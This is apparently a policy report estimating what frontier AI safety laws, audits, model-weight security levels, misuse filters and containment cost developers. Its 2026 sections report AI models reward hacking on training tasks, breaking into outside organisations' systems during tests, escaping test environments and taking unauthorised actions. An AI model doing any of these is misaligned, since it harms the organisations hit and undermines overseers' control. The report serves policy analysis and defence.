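On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an external auditor. It is unclear whether any outside evaluators have started work inside either company.

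Embedded evaluators could solve some of the problems with yearly audits. They would see changes as they happened and learn where to look, and the company would set up secure access only once. But they might become too friendly with the people they work beside. Rotating them would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

The price depends on how many evaluators there are and who pays them. Five people working 220 days a year at $3,000 a day would cost $3.3 million, nearly twice the fees for the middle audit. If a charity or a government paid their salaries, the company would cover only the cost of access and its own employees' time.

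From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit even if a developer has embedded evaluators. The evaluators' employer could do the audit if it met the rules on competence and financial independence, and it would already have much of the evidence. Otherwise the developer would have to pay a second firm, which could save time by starting from the evaluators' records.

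## Securing models and containing agents

An auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer keeps the promises in its safety framework, and those about security are likely to be the most expensive to keep. A company can spend a few weeks of staff time describing how it protects its model weights, but protecting them from a foreign intelligence service would take specially built data centres, chips with security features that manufacturers don't yet offer, and researchers who accept working more slowly.

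### Describing security or achieving it

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (Mayer Brown, 2025). "Unreleased" presumably covers any weights the company hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use only through the company's servers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the company must describe how it "implements" such practices, so it needs to have some, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for them. If engineers and lawyers spend 200 hours on the description at $400 an hour, the description costs $80,000.

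A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so one that promises to keep model weights on isolated servers must pay for those servers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that honestly described weak security could satisfy California's requirements but not the EU's. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must also name the attackers its security is meant to stop, which must include "non-state external threats" and insiders.

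"Adequate" security could cost a company almost nothing or billions of dollars, depending on who might try to steal the model.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The budgets in the table come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which restates RAND's categories of attacker. The last column is a judgement based on the measures RAND lists.

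| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget | Typical measures | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software | Ordinary IT spending |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security tests | Security staff available at all hours |
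| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million | Few people with access, approval by several people, software that prevents copying | More staff and slower research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security | New hardware and less convenient work |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Special buildings, years of preparation, limits on use |

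Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal that copy no matter how well the first is protected.

RAND's benchmarks list security measures but not their prices, though RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. The experts it consulted largely agreed on what the first two levels require. They disagreed about fundamentals at the top two, and most of all about measures that would slow down research. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Legislators who required SL4 would therefore have to decide a question on which these experts disagree.

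### What the lower levels cost

Any large software company needs most of SL1 and SL2, whether or not it trains AI models. It has to control who logs in, encrypt its disks, install updates and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Many business customers also expect their suppliers to have ISO 27001 certification, which means an outside body has checked how the company manages information security. RAND's experts believed that many organisations already had many of these measures.

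In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data centre operators, fewer than half of the operators surveyed had a dedicated cybersecurity team. This matters to AI developers that rent computing power, because they depend partly on the security of data centres run by others.

SL3 is the first level that noticeably affects how researchers work, because it has to stop employees as well as outsiders from stealing the weights. The company gives fewer people access to the weights. The others use software that lets them run or study the model but not copy it, and several people have to approve anything riskier. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading US developer could interact with model weights in their daily research. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The number matters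 less if software keeps those employees from copying the weights.

A rough yearly cost for SL3, beyond ordinary security, might look like this:

- 100 security engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads: $50 million
- an elite outside team of 10 that attacks the company's systems for 120 days at $3,000 a day each: $3.6 million
- 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each who lose 2% of their working time: $10 million

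The total is about $64 million, or 800 times the cost of the written description. All of these numbers are guesses. The total would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and 13% of revenue for a company that makes $500 million. The smaller company would need a smaller team, but even a quarter of the cost would be 3% of its revenue, far more than any paperwork estimate for the state laws.

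Wasted computing power could cost more than wasted staff time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts lost computing time among the costs of containing an actual or suspected intrusion. Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing power for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if security checks left 1% of it idle, the company would lose about $119 million a year.

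### What it costs to stop a state

At SL4, developers can no longer rely on software alone. One of RAND's measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. This slows theft because weights are large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, the size Dean uses. A text answer is only a few kilobytes, but a busy service sends millions of them, and the limit has to be high enough to let them all through, so it protects a popular model less well. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it very useful and nearly free, while others thought it would severely harm legitimate use.

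SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except while processing it. In 2024, RAND considered this promising but not ready for regular use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still identified gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor. Manufacturers also generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take chip makers years to develop, so a developer that needs them next year can't buy them.

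Thiergart and colleagues lead a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although this doesn't mean that they endorse every requirement. The draft standard concentrates on what companies have to plan years ahead:

- The developer's most sensitive network has no connection to the internet, and the weights sit in an even more isolated part of it, called a weight enclave.
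- Nobody can write and run code freely inside an enclave. Staff have to test and sign every program first.
- Each enclave has to fit in one building. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites as companies do now.
- Rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals and no wireless devices.
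- Two people with the highest clearance must be present, and they escort everyone else.

Some of these measures cost less than they might seem to. Keeping two cleared people in a room around the clock takes at least 8.4 full-time employees (2 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40), which comes to about $1.7 million a year at $200,000 each. The restriction on training across several sites could cost far more, because a developer might have to build one huge data centre instead of using several it already has.

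Few people have put a price on SL5 as a whole. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". But he gives no breakdown, and most of that money would probably be needed even for an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a large AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year to own and run. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site with no special protection against spies costs $8.5 billion a year, or $34 billion over four years. Nevo's estimate therefore doesn't show how much the security itself adds. He also wants the government to own the facilities, in which case taxpayers might bear much of the cost.

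Conventional physical security is a small part of a data centre's construction budget. The Security Industry Association (2025), whose members sell security equipment, cites an older rule of thumb of 1–1.5% of construction costs and says that many projects now need more. If a 100-megawatt data centre costs $1 billion excluding chips, the rule implies spending $10–15 million on security. Spending five times as much would add $40–60 million.

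A late opening could easily cost more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. If special walls, inspections and background checks delayed the opening by three months, the loss would be about $125 million, assuming the loss is proportional to the delay. This is a good reason to design security in from the start. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, argues that doing so is simpler and cheaper than changing a finished building, and that some features can't be added later.

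In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could build SL5 data centres with proven technology, as long as the centres only run models and don't train them. Data would pass through devices that physically allow it to flow in only one direction. Such a centre would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials, not general use. A developer would still need other data centres for ordinary customers, and would have to decide which models were too dangerous to keep in them.

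A legislator who wanted to require SL4 or SL5 today would also have no finished standard to cite. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published a first public draft of its guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), and the task force's standard is only at version 0.1. Until these are final, a company couldn't be sure what it had to build, and mistakes in a data centre are expensive to correct.

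### Where developers stand

Developers rarely say which of RAND's security levels they have reached, since a precise answer would help attackers. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 at the end of 2024, mainly because too many employees could access the weights, and that Google might be at SL3. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 task force gave a personal estimate that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

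Companies' own statements were roughly consistent with this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its stricter security was meant to stop sophisticated criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed at the company. That level of security falls a little short of SL3. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI hadn't committed to any specific level even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

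These assessments are more than a year old, and models have become much more attractive to steal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company has changed since. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services prove their identity to each other. Several of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL3, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached a particular level. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft and sabotage as a goal and says that many of the company's goals need large efforts across the company. The cost is therefore spread over many departments and doesn't appear in any single budget.

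### Filters against misuse

Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop a customer from asking the model for help with a weapon, so developers also run classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic runs them on all its generally released models. Classifiers cost money every time someone uses the model.

Filters now need much less computing power. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a prototype of its filters increased the computing power needed to serve a model by about 24%. In January 2026 it reported that a redesigned version added only about 1%. Much of the reduction came from running a light check on every conversation and a more intensive one only on those that looked suspicious.

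Anthropic spent up to $3.02 billion on computing power for paying and free users in the first half of 2026. If filters covered all of that use, they would cost about $30 million over the six months if they added 1% to computing costs, and about $725 million if they added 24%. At 1%, they would cost about $5 million a month, which is more than the highest estimate for a year's paperwork under the RAISE Act.

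Filters also block some harmless requests, about 0.05% of ordinary traffic for the new version, according to Anthropic. If the company lost the same share of its revenue, the loss would be about $17 million for the first nine months of 2026. The real loss is probably smaller, because most people can rephrase a question, but it is concentrated among customers such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

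### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how much other work a developer gives up when it treats security as urgent. In early April, the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous agents that its usual access controls no longer worked. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual training work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

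At an assumed $500,000 per engineer, 150 engineers cost $75 million a year. But the move was temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Three months is a fairer assumption:

cost = 150 × $500,000 × 3/12 ≈ $19 million

That is still about 17 times the highest estimate of a year's paperwork costs under the RAISE Act, but only about 0.16% of the company's second-quarter revenue. The figure excludes the researchers and the postponed features. The postponements don't seem to have cost much in the short run, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, though nobody can say how much it would have grown without them.

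In February, Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training after the model began exploiting flaws in its tasks to earn rewards without doing the work. The company spent an average of $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If the training run used a tenth of that, the three days would have cost about $15 million. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and had to fix those tasks before using them again.

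The incidents came to light in July, after most of this work. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found the three break-ins by its models. They had happened during tests in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately included internet access. Anthropic's spring effort had missed this danger because it focused on the company's own systems and checked most test records only by sampling, usually after the test had ended.

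OpenAI then paused some of its training, and Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. In the meantime, it built software that detects when a model tries to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved its most dangerous tests to better-isolated systems.

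The cost of a pause depends on whether the developer can use the chips for other work. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If the pause had left 5% of that capacity idle for three weeks, the company would have wasted about $114 million, six times the estimate for the engineers. It probably wasted much less, because it could use the chips for other training or for customers. A developer that stopped all work in a one-gigawatt data centre could not do this, and would lose about $163 million a week, based on Epoch AI's figure for the yearly cost of such a centre.

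### Whether the law required these steps

No frontier AI law in force that summer required developers to pause training or transfer engineers. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law hadn't taken effect. SB 53 was in force, but it mainly requires a company to follow its own framework. If a company had committed in its framework to containing agents during tests, it had to repair a broken test environment, but it could choose how.

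SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But break-ins at a few companies are unlikely to reach the definition's thresholds for casualties or damage, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also too small to explain what Anthropic spent, since moving the engineers cost about 20 times as much.

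Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring these steps, because it obliges providers to reduce systemic risks such as loss of control. But it isn't settled whether the Act covers models still in testing, and the AI Office could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, four months after Anthropic started moving engineers. The duty already applied when Anthropic started, so it may have had some influence, but the company attributes the decision to its growing exposure to attack.

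Ordinary law may have mattered more after July. A company that knows its agents can escape and carries on as before would have a weak defense if a victim sued it for negligence. Developers may therefore have borne part of the cost of the summer's pauses to reduce their risk of lawsuits, which they would have wanted to do even without any AI law.

### What the incidents cost others

Anthropic's account doesn't include the three organisations' losses. A victim has to at least find out what the intruder saw, replace passwords and keys, and check for anything left behind. Ten consultants working for a month at $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for outside cybersecurity work, would cost about $237,000. The same work for Hugging Face and the three organisations would cost a little under $1 million in total.

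The cost could have been far higher. In 2025, some data centre operators told the Uptime Institute that their worst cyber incident had cost more than $50 million. RAND cites an estimate that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from company to company in 2017, cost over $10 billion. People carried out that attack, and the 2026 incidents were far smaller, but it shows how much damage malicious software can do when it spreads beyond its first target.

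The organisations that test models for developers also have more work. Anthropic now asks anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the test environment before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor the model throughout. If these steps took two specialists five extra days at $3,000 a day each, they would add $30,000 to the cost of an evaluation. A non-profit or government tester would pay this unless the developer covered it.

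## Which of these costs developers already bear

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in 2026, though no US law required it to. Supporters of frontier AI regulation argue more broadly that the laws cost developers little because developers already do most of what the laws require. This is largely true of documents, but mostly untrue of audits. The argument also assumes that developers will continue work they are free to stop.

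### From the Seoul promises to the state laws

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

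All five of those developers have since published a framework, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU now require one, so the added cost should be small.

The laws resemble existing practice because legislators borrowed from it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by Caroli and Mehta for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of laws, bills and voluntary commitments and finds four duties in all nine: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks and reduce them.

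Caroli and Mehta also found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those close to industry practice passed. Legislators dropped the shutdown switch and the ban on releasing models that are too dangerous, and they dropped the compulsory audit everywhere except Illinois. The remaining duties cost developers little partly because legislators removed the expensive ones. The Assembly committee's description of SB 1047 as "not onerous" in 2024 was harder to justify, because that bill still contained all three provisions.

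### What five developers did before the law

The table compares the duties with what each company had done by the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, except where an entry gives another date.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | What the laws added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since 2023 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 | Since 2025 | Since 2025 | Penalties for breaking it, a yearly review, and 30 days to publish changes |
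| Report on each new model | Usually, but not for GPT-4.1 | Yes, for major models | Yes, but weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, but brief on severe risks | Yes, but weeks late for Grok 4 | A deadline: the day of release in the US states |
| Substantive tests for severe risks, mid-2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Published summaries in the states; required tests in the EU |
| Agreement on testing by the US government before release | Yes | Yes | From 2026 | None listed by CSIS | From 2026 | Nothing in the states; outside evaluation in the EU, with exceptions |
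| Incident reports to a regulator by a fixed deadline | No | No | No | No | No | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 2 to 15 days in the EU |
| Regular summaries for the state of risks from internal use | No | No | No | No | No | Usually every three months |
| Published yearly audit of compliance with the framework | No | No | No | No | No | Required in Illinois from 2028 |

The argument is strongest for frameworks. All five companies already had one, so they mainly had to pay lawyers to check it against the law and set up a process for publishing changes.

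Reports on new models were less regular. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. Publishing a report by the release date costs almost nothing if the company has finished its tests. If it hasn't, it must delay the release or disclose the missing tests in its report. It can do the latter because SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run.

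Testing differed more between companies. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The EU Code's testing duties should therefore have cost Meta and xAI more than those three, whether or not they signed the Code's safety chapter, because Article 55 applies to them anyway.

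No company had a routine for sending incident reports or quarterly risk summaries to a state office, because no state had asked for them. But these reports are cheap to write, and most of the facts in them come from monitoring that developers already do.

The audit is both new and expensive. To see how much this matters, take three of the earlier estimates: $1.1 million for a first year of paperwork, $240,000 for adapting that paperwork to two more states, and $2.5 million for an Illinois audit. Suppose a developer would have done half of the original paperwork anyway:

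compliance cost = $1.1 million + $0.24 million + $2.5 million = $3.84 million

incremental cost = $0.55 million + $0.24 million + $2.5 million = $3.29 million

Developers already perform most of the duties on the list, but most of the cost would be new to them. Subtracting existing practice reduces the total by only 14%. The reduction would be 29% even if the developer would have done all of the original paperwork anyway.

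A company can also earn a "yes" in the table with thin work. CSIS reports that the Midas Project graded leading developers on how well they kept their Seoul promises, giving Anthropic a B– and the others a C or worse. SaferAI's highest rating for a company's risk management was 34%. Groups that campaign for stricter rules may grade harshly, but Bommasani and colleagues, who took no position on any bill, also wrote in June 2025 that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. A law that required thorough work would therefore add more to a developer's costs than the table suggests.

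### Promises that developers can withdraw

Developers have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises, which weakens the case for subtracting the cost of voluntary work from the cost of a law. At the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them hadn't yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

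Anthropic, the company with the best grades, made the most important reversal. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. The company pledged to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

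Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider that easing its AI safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Either way, the old pledge makes a poor baseline because it was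 a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in later years.

Developers don't always act less cautiously after weakening a promise. In April 2026, two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

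The policy change did not change the cost of the US state laws, because none of them requires a developer to pause. But Anthropic has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires a provider that finds a risk too high to add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead. Before February, Anthropic's own policy might have forced the same delay, so an economist could have excluded that delay from the cost of the EU law. Now much more of it would count, although Anthropic would lose the same revenue in both cases.

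### Why a company might promise less

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to commit to less in it.

Suppose a developer considers promising to repeat a test within 30 days of every major update. It expects a 10% chance of missing a deadline during the year, and a missed deadline would cost $1 million in penalties and $500,000 in legal fees.

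yearly cost of the promise = 10% × $1.5 million = $150,000

The company can avoid this cost by deleting the sentence and still running the test, but outsiders can then no longer hold it to a deadline. If money later gets tight or a competitor is about to release a better model, the company can skip the test without breaking the law.

Keeping two documents has a similar effect, because it lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the one that is harder to enforce. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. Companies may have good reasons for the separation, such as keeping legal definitions out of a policy that engineers use every day.

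Other pressures discourage companies from promising less. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain material changes to its framework within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken a promise. Customers and journalists compare companies' frameworks, and the EU Code sets minimum contents for companies that sign it. No one has shown that SB 53 caused any company to promise less, and Anthropic blamed its change of policy on too little regulation.

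### How the incremental cost can grow

A law can cost developers little on the day it passes and much more a few years later, even if nobody amends it. In the earlier example, a developer spends $10 million a year on tests a law requires and would have spent $9 million anyway, so the law costs it $1 million a year. Suppose that three years later competition is fiercer, and without the law the company would have cut its testing to $4 million. The law now costs it $6 million a year.

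incremental cost in the fourth year = $10 million − $4 million = $6 million

The company spends $10 million in both years, but the law costs it more in the second year because it prevents a cut that the company would otherwise have made. The law also achieves more that year, since $6 million of the testing would not have happened without it. A legislator can't claim both that a law will cost almost nothing and that it will stop developers from cutting back on safety, unless the claims refer to different years or different developers.

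The baseline can also rise. After the escapes and break-ins of 2026, developers added monitoring and stricter isolation that no state law required. If they keep these measures, a future law requiring them will add little to their costs.

Once a law is in force, nobody can observe what developers would have done without it. If every developer publishes a framework in 2029, some may be doing so only because they have to. Companies could help by recording now what they spend on each kind of work. Regulators could compare developers just above a threshold with those just below it, though there are very few of either.

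### Costs that developers ought to bear

Supporters of regulation also argue that developers should pay these costs whether or not they already do. A developer that skips a safety test saves money, while much of the risk falls on other people. Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had no say in how the companies ran their tests, but had to investigate the intrusions and secure their systems. If developers pay for precautions, they have to weigh those risks when they decide what to build and how fast.

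The law of negligence follows similar reasoning. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed it as a formula. Someone who fails to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. For an audit that costs $2.5 million and a potential harm of $1 billion, the break-even point is 0.25%. If the audit reduces the yearly chance of such a harm by more than that, it's worth the money. For a $10 billion harm, the break-even point is 0.025%.

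This suggests using what a careful company would spend as the baseline instead. If ordinary care required $9 million of testing, the developer that would have cut its testing to $4 million was already falling $5 million short of its duty under ordinary negligence law. Of the $6 million that the safety law adds, only the remaining $1 million is a new obligation.

No court has decided how much testing a careful frontier developer does, so nobody can yet say how much of the $9 million developers already bear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a statutory duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A statute would establish that the duty exists, but courts or regulators would still have to decide what it requires.

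Lawsuits alone give a company too little reason to prevent the very worst accidents, because it can't pay for damage greater than its assets and insurance. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Requiring precautions in advance avoids both problems.

### Objections to making developers pay

Critics can accept all of this and still object to the cost, because the developer in the example has to pay the full $6 million even if it deserves to. Whether developers have a right to complain is a separate question from how they will react, so a government that wants to know whether the company will train fewer models or stay out of a market has to count the full amount.

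Developers may also pass the cost on to their customers, and customers' costs can affect developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that supporters of regulating models rather than their uses want to place the burden on developers so that customers can adopt AI more freely. It also notes that rules for uses burden developers, because customers who face higher compliance costs buy less.

The duties in the US state laws would add little to prices. A $2.5 million audit is 0.02% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, or less than half a cent on a $20 monthly subscription. For a company with $500 million in revenue, it is 10 cents. Even these figures may be too high, because an audit doesn't make it more expensive to serve another customer. Costs that rise with use, such as filters that add 1% to the computing power for every answer, are more likely to raise prices.

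New competitors have a stronger complaint. In the 2021 dispute over quality management systems, Mueller argued that a duty established companies already meet protects them from entrants that don't. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*, critics close to the White House now similarly argue that frontier developers want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. The states' revenue threshold addresses this complaint for start-ups, but not for companies just above it.

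Some supporters of regulation share the objection that a duty may add little safety. The moral case for making developers pay covers only precautions that reduce harm, which excludes frameworks full of vague promises and audits that check only whether the documents exist. CSIS cites a warning in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards, and that nobody knows how well many protections work in practice. No study has measured whether audits of AI developers reduce the chance of a disaster at all, so it is unclear whether an audit would reach the 0.25% break-even point, even though that figure looks low. The best evidence for now is indirect, such as whether auditors find problems and companies fix them.

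### What the companies' own support shows

OpenAI's position changed quickly. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By July 2026, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), was welcoming the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. On 9 September he asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should apply only to the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems.

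He also endorsed four California bills, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. NDTV reports that the company had lobbied against some. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them, because the legislature had already passed all four, and neither of the two on auditing, which Newsom signed the same day, requires a developer to hire an auditor. OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence, since the company will have to pay for an audit every year.

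A company that supports a rule presumably expects to gain more than it pays, but the rule could still be expensive. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* points out that OpenAI made its appeal after several of its agents had escaped from tests and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI may have valued public trust, one national standard in place of many, or higher costs for its rivals.

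Companies may also support binding rules because acting alone is more expensive. If one developer delays a model by four weeks for more testing, its customers may switch to a competitor. If every developer must run the same tests, each loses less. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause pledge. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators. A duty can therefore cost a developer less as a law than as a voluntary promise, provided the law covers its main competitors, including those abroad.

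In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law for the largest developers that included no security measures. This surprised CSIS, because the other eight sets of rules included them and Anthropic had strict security of its own. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the proposal simple, but the omission also left it free to decide how much to spend on its most expensive kind of safety work.

Anthropic's newer proposal, a draft federal bill it has shared with members of Congress, goes much further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or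 causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws.

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a developer of very large models if it has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts. A new lab with a large research budget and no revenue would therefore have to comply, whereas SB 53 exempts such a lab from most of its requirements. The same test would have covered Anthropic in 2024, and a company that spends $1 billion on research can afford a $2.5 million audit, though critics could see the test as a way to burden rivals.

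Trade associations often oppose regulation more strongly than their members do in public. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in working out what a frontier developer pays to comply with SB 53.

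On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that they promised:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems
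- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies committed to all four whether or not they become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. But the accord is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also lets each company choose its own auditor and testing methods. A company could meet the accord's terms with a thorough yearly audit or a short visit from a consultant.

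The accord could still lower the cost that the Illinois audit requirement adds. If a developer hires a serious auditor because of the accord, and that auditor does 80% of the work Illinois will require, the law adds only $500,000 to the developer's costs. If the developer has let the promise lapse by January 2028, the law adds the full $2.5 million.
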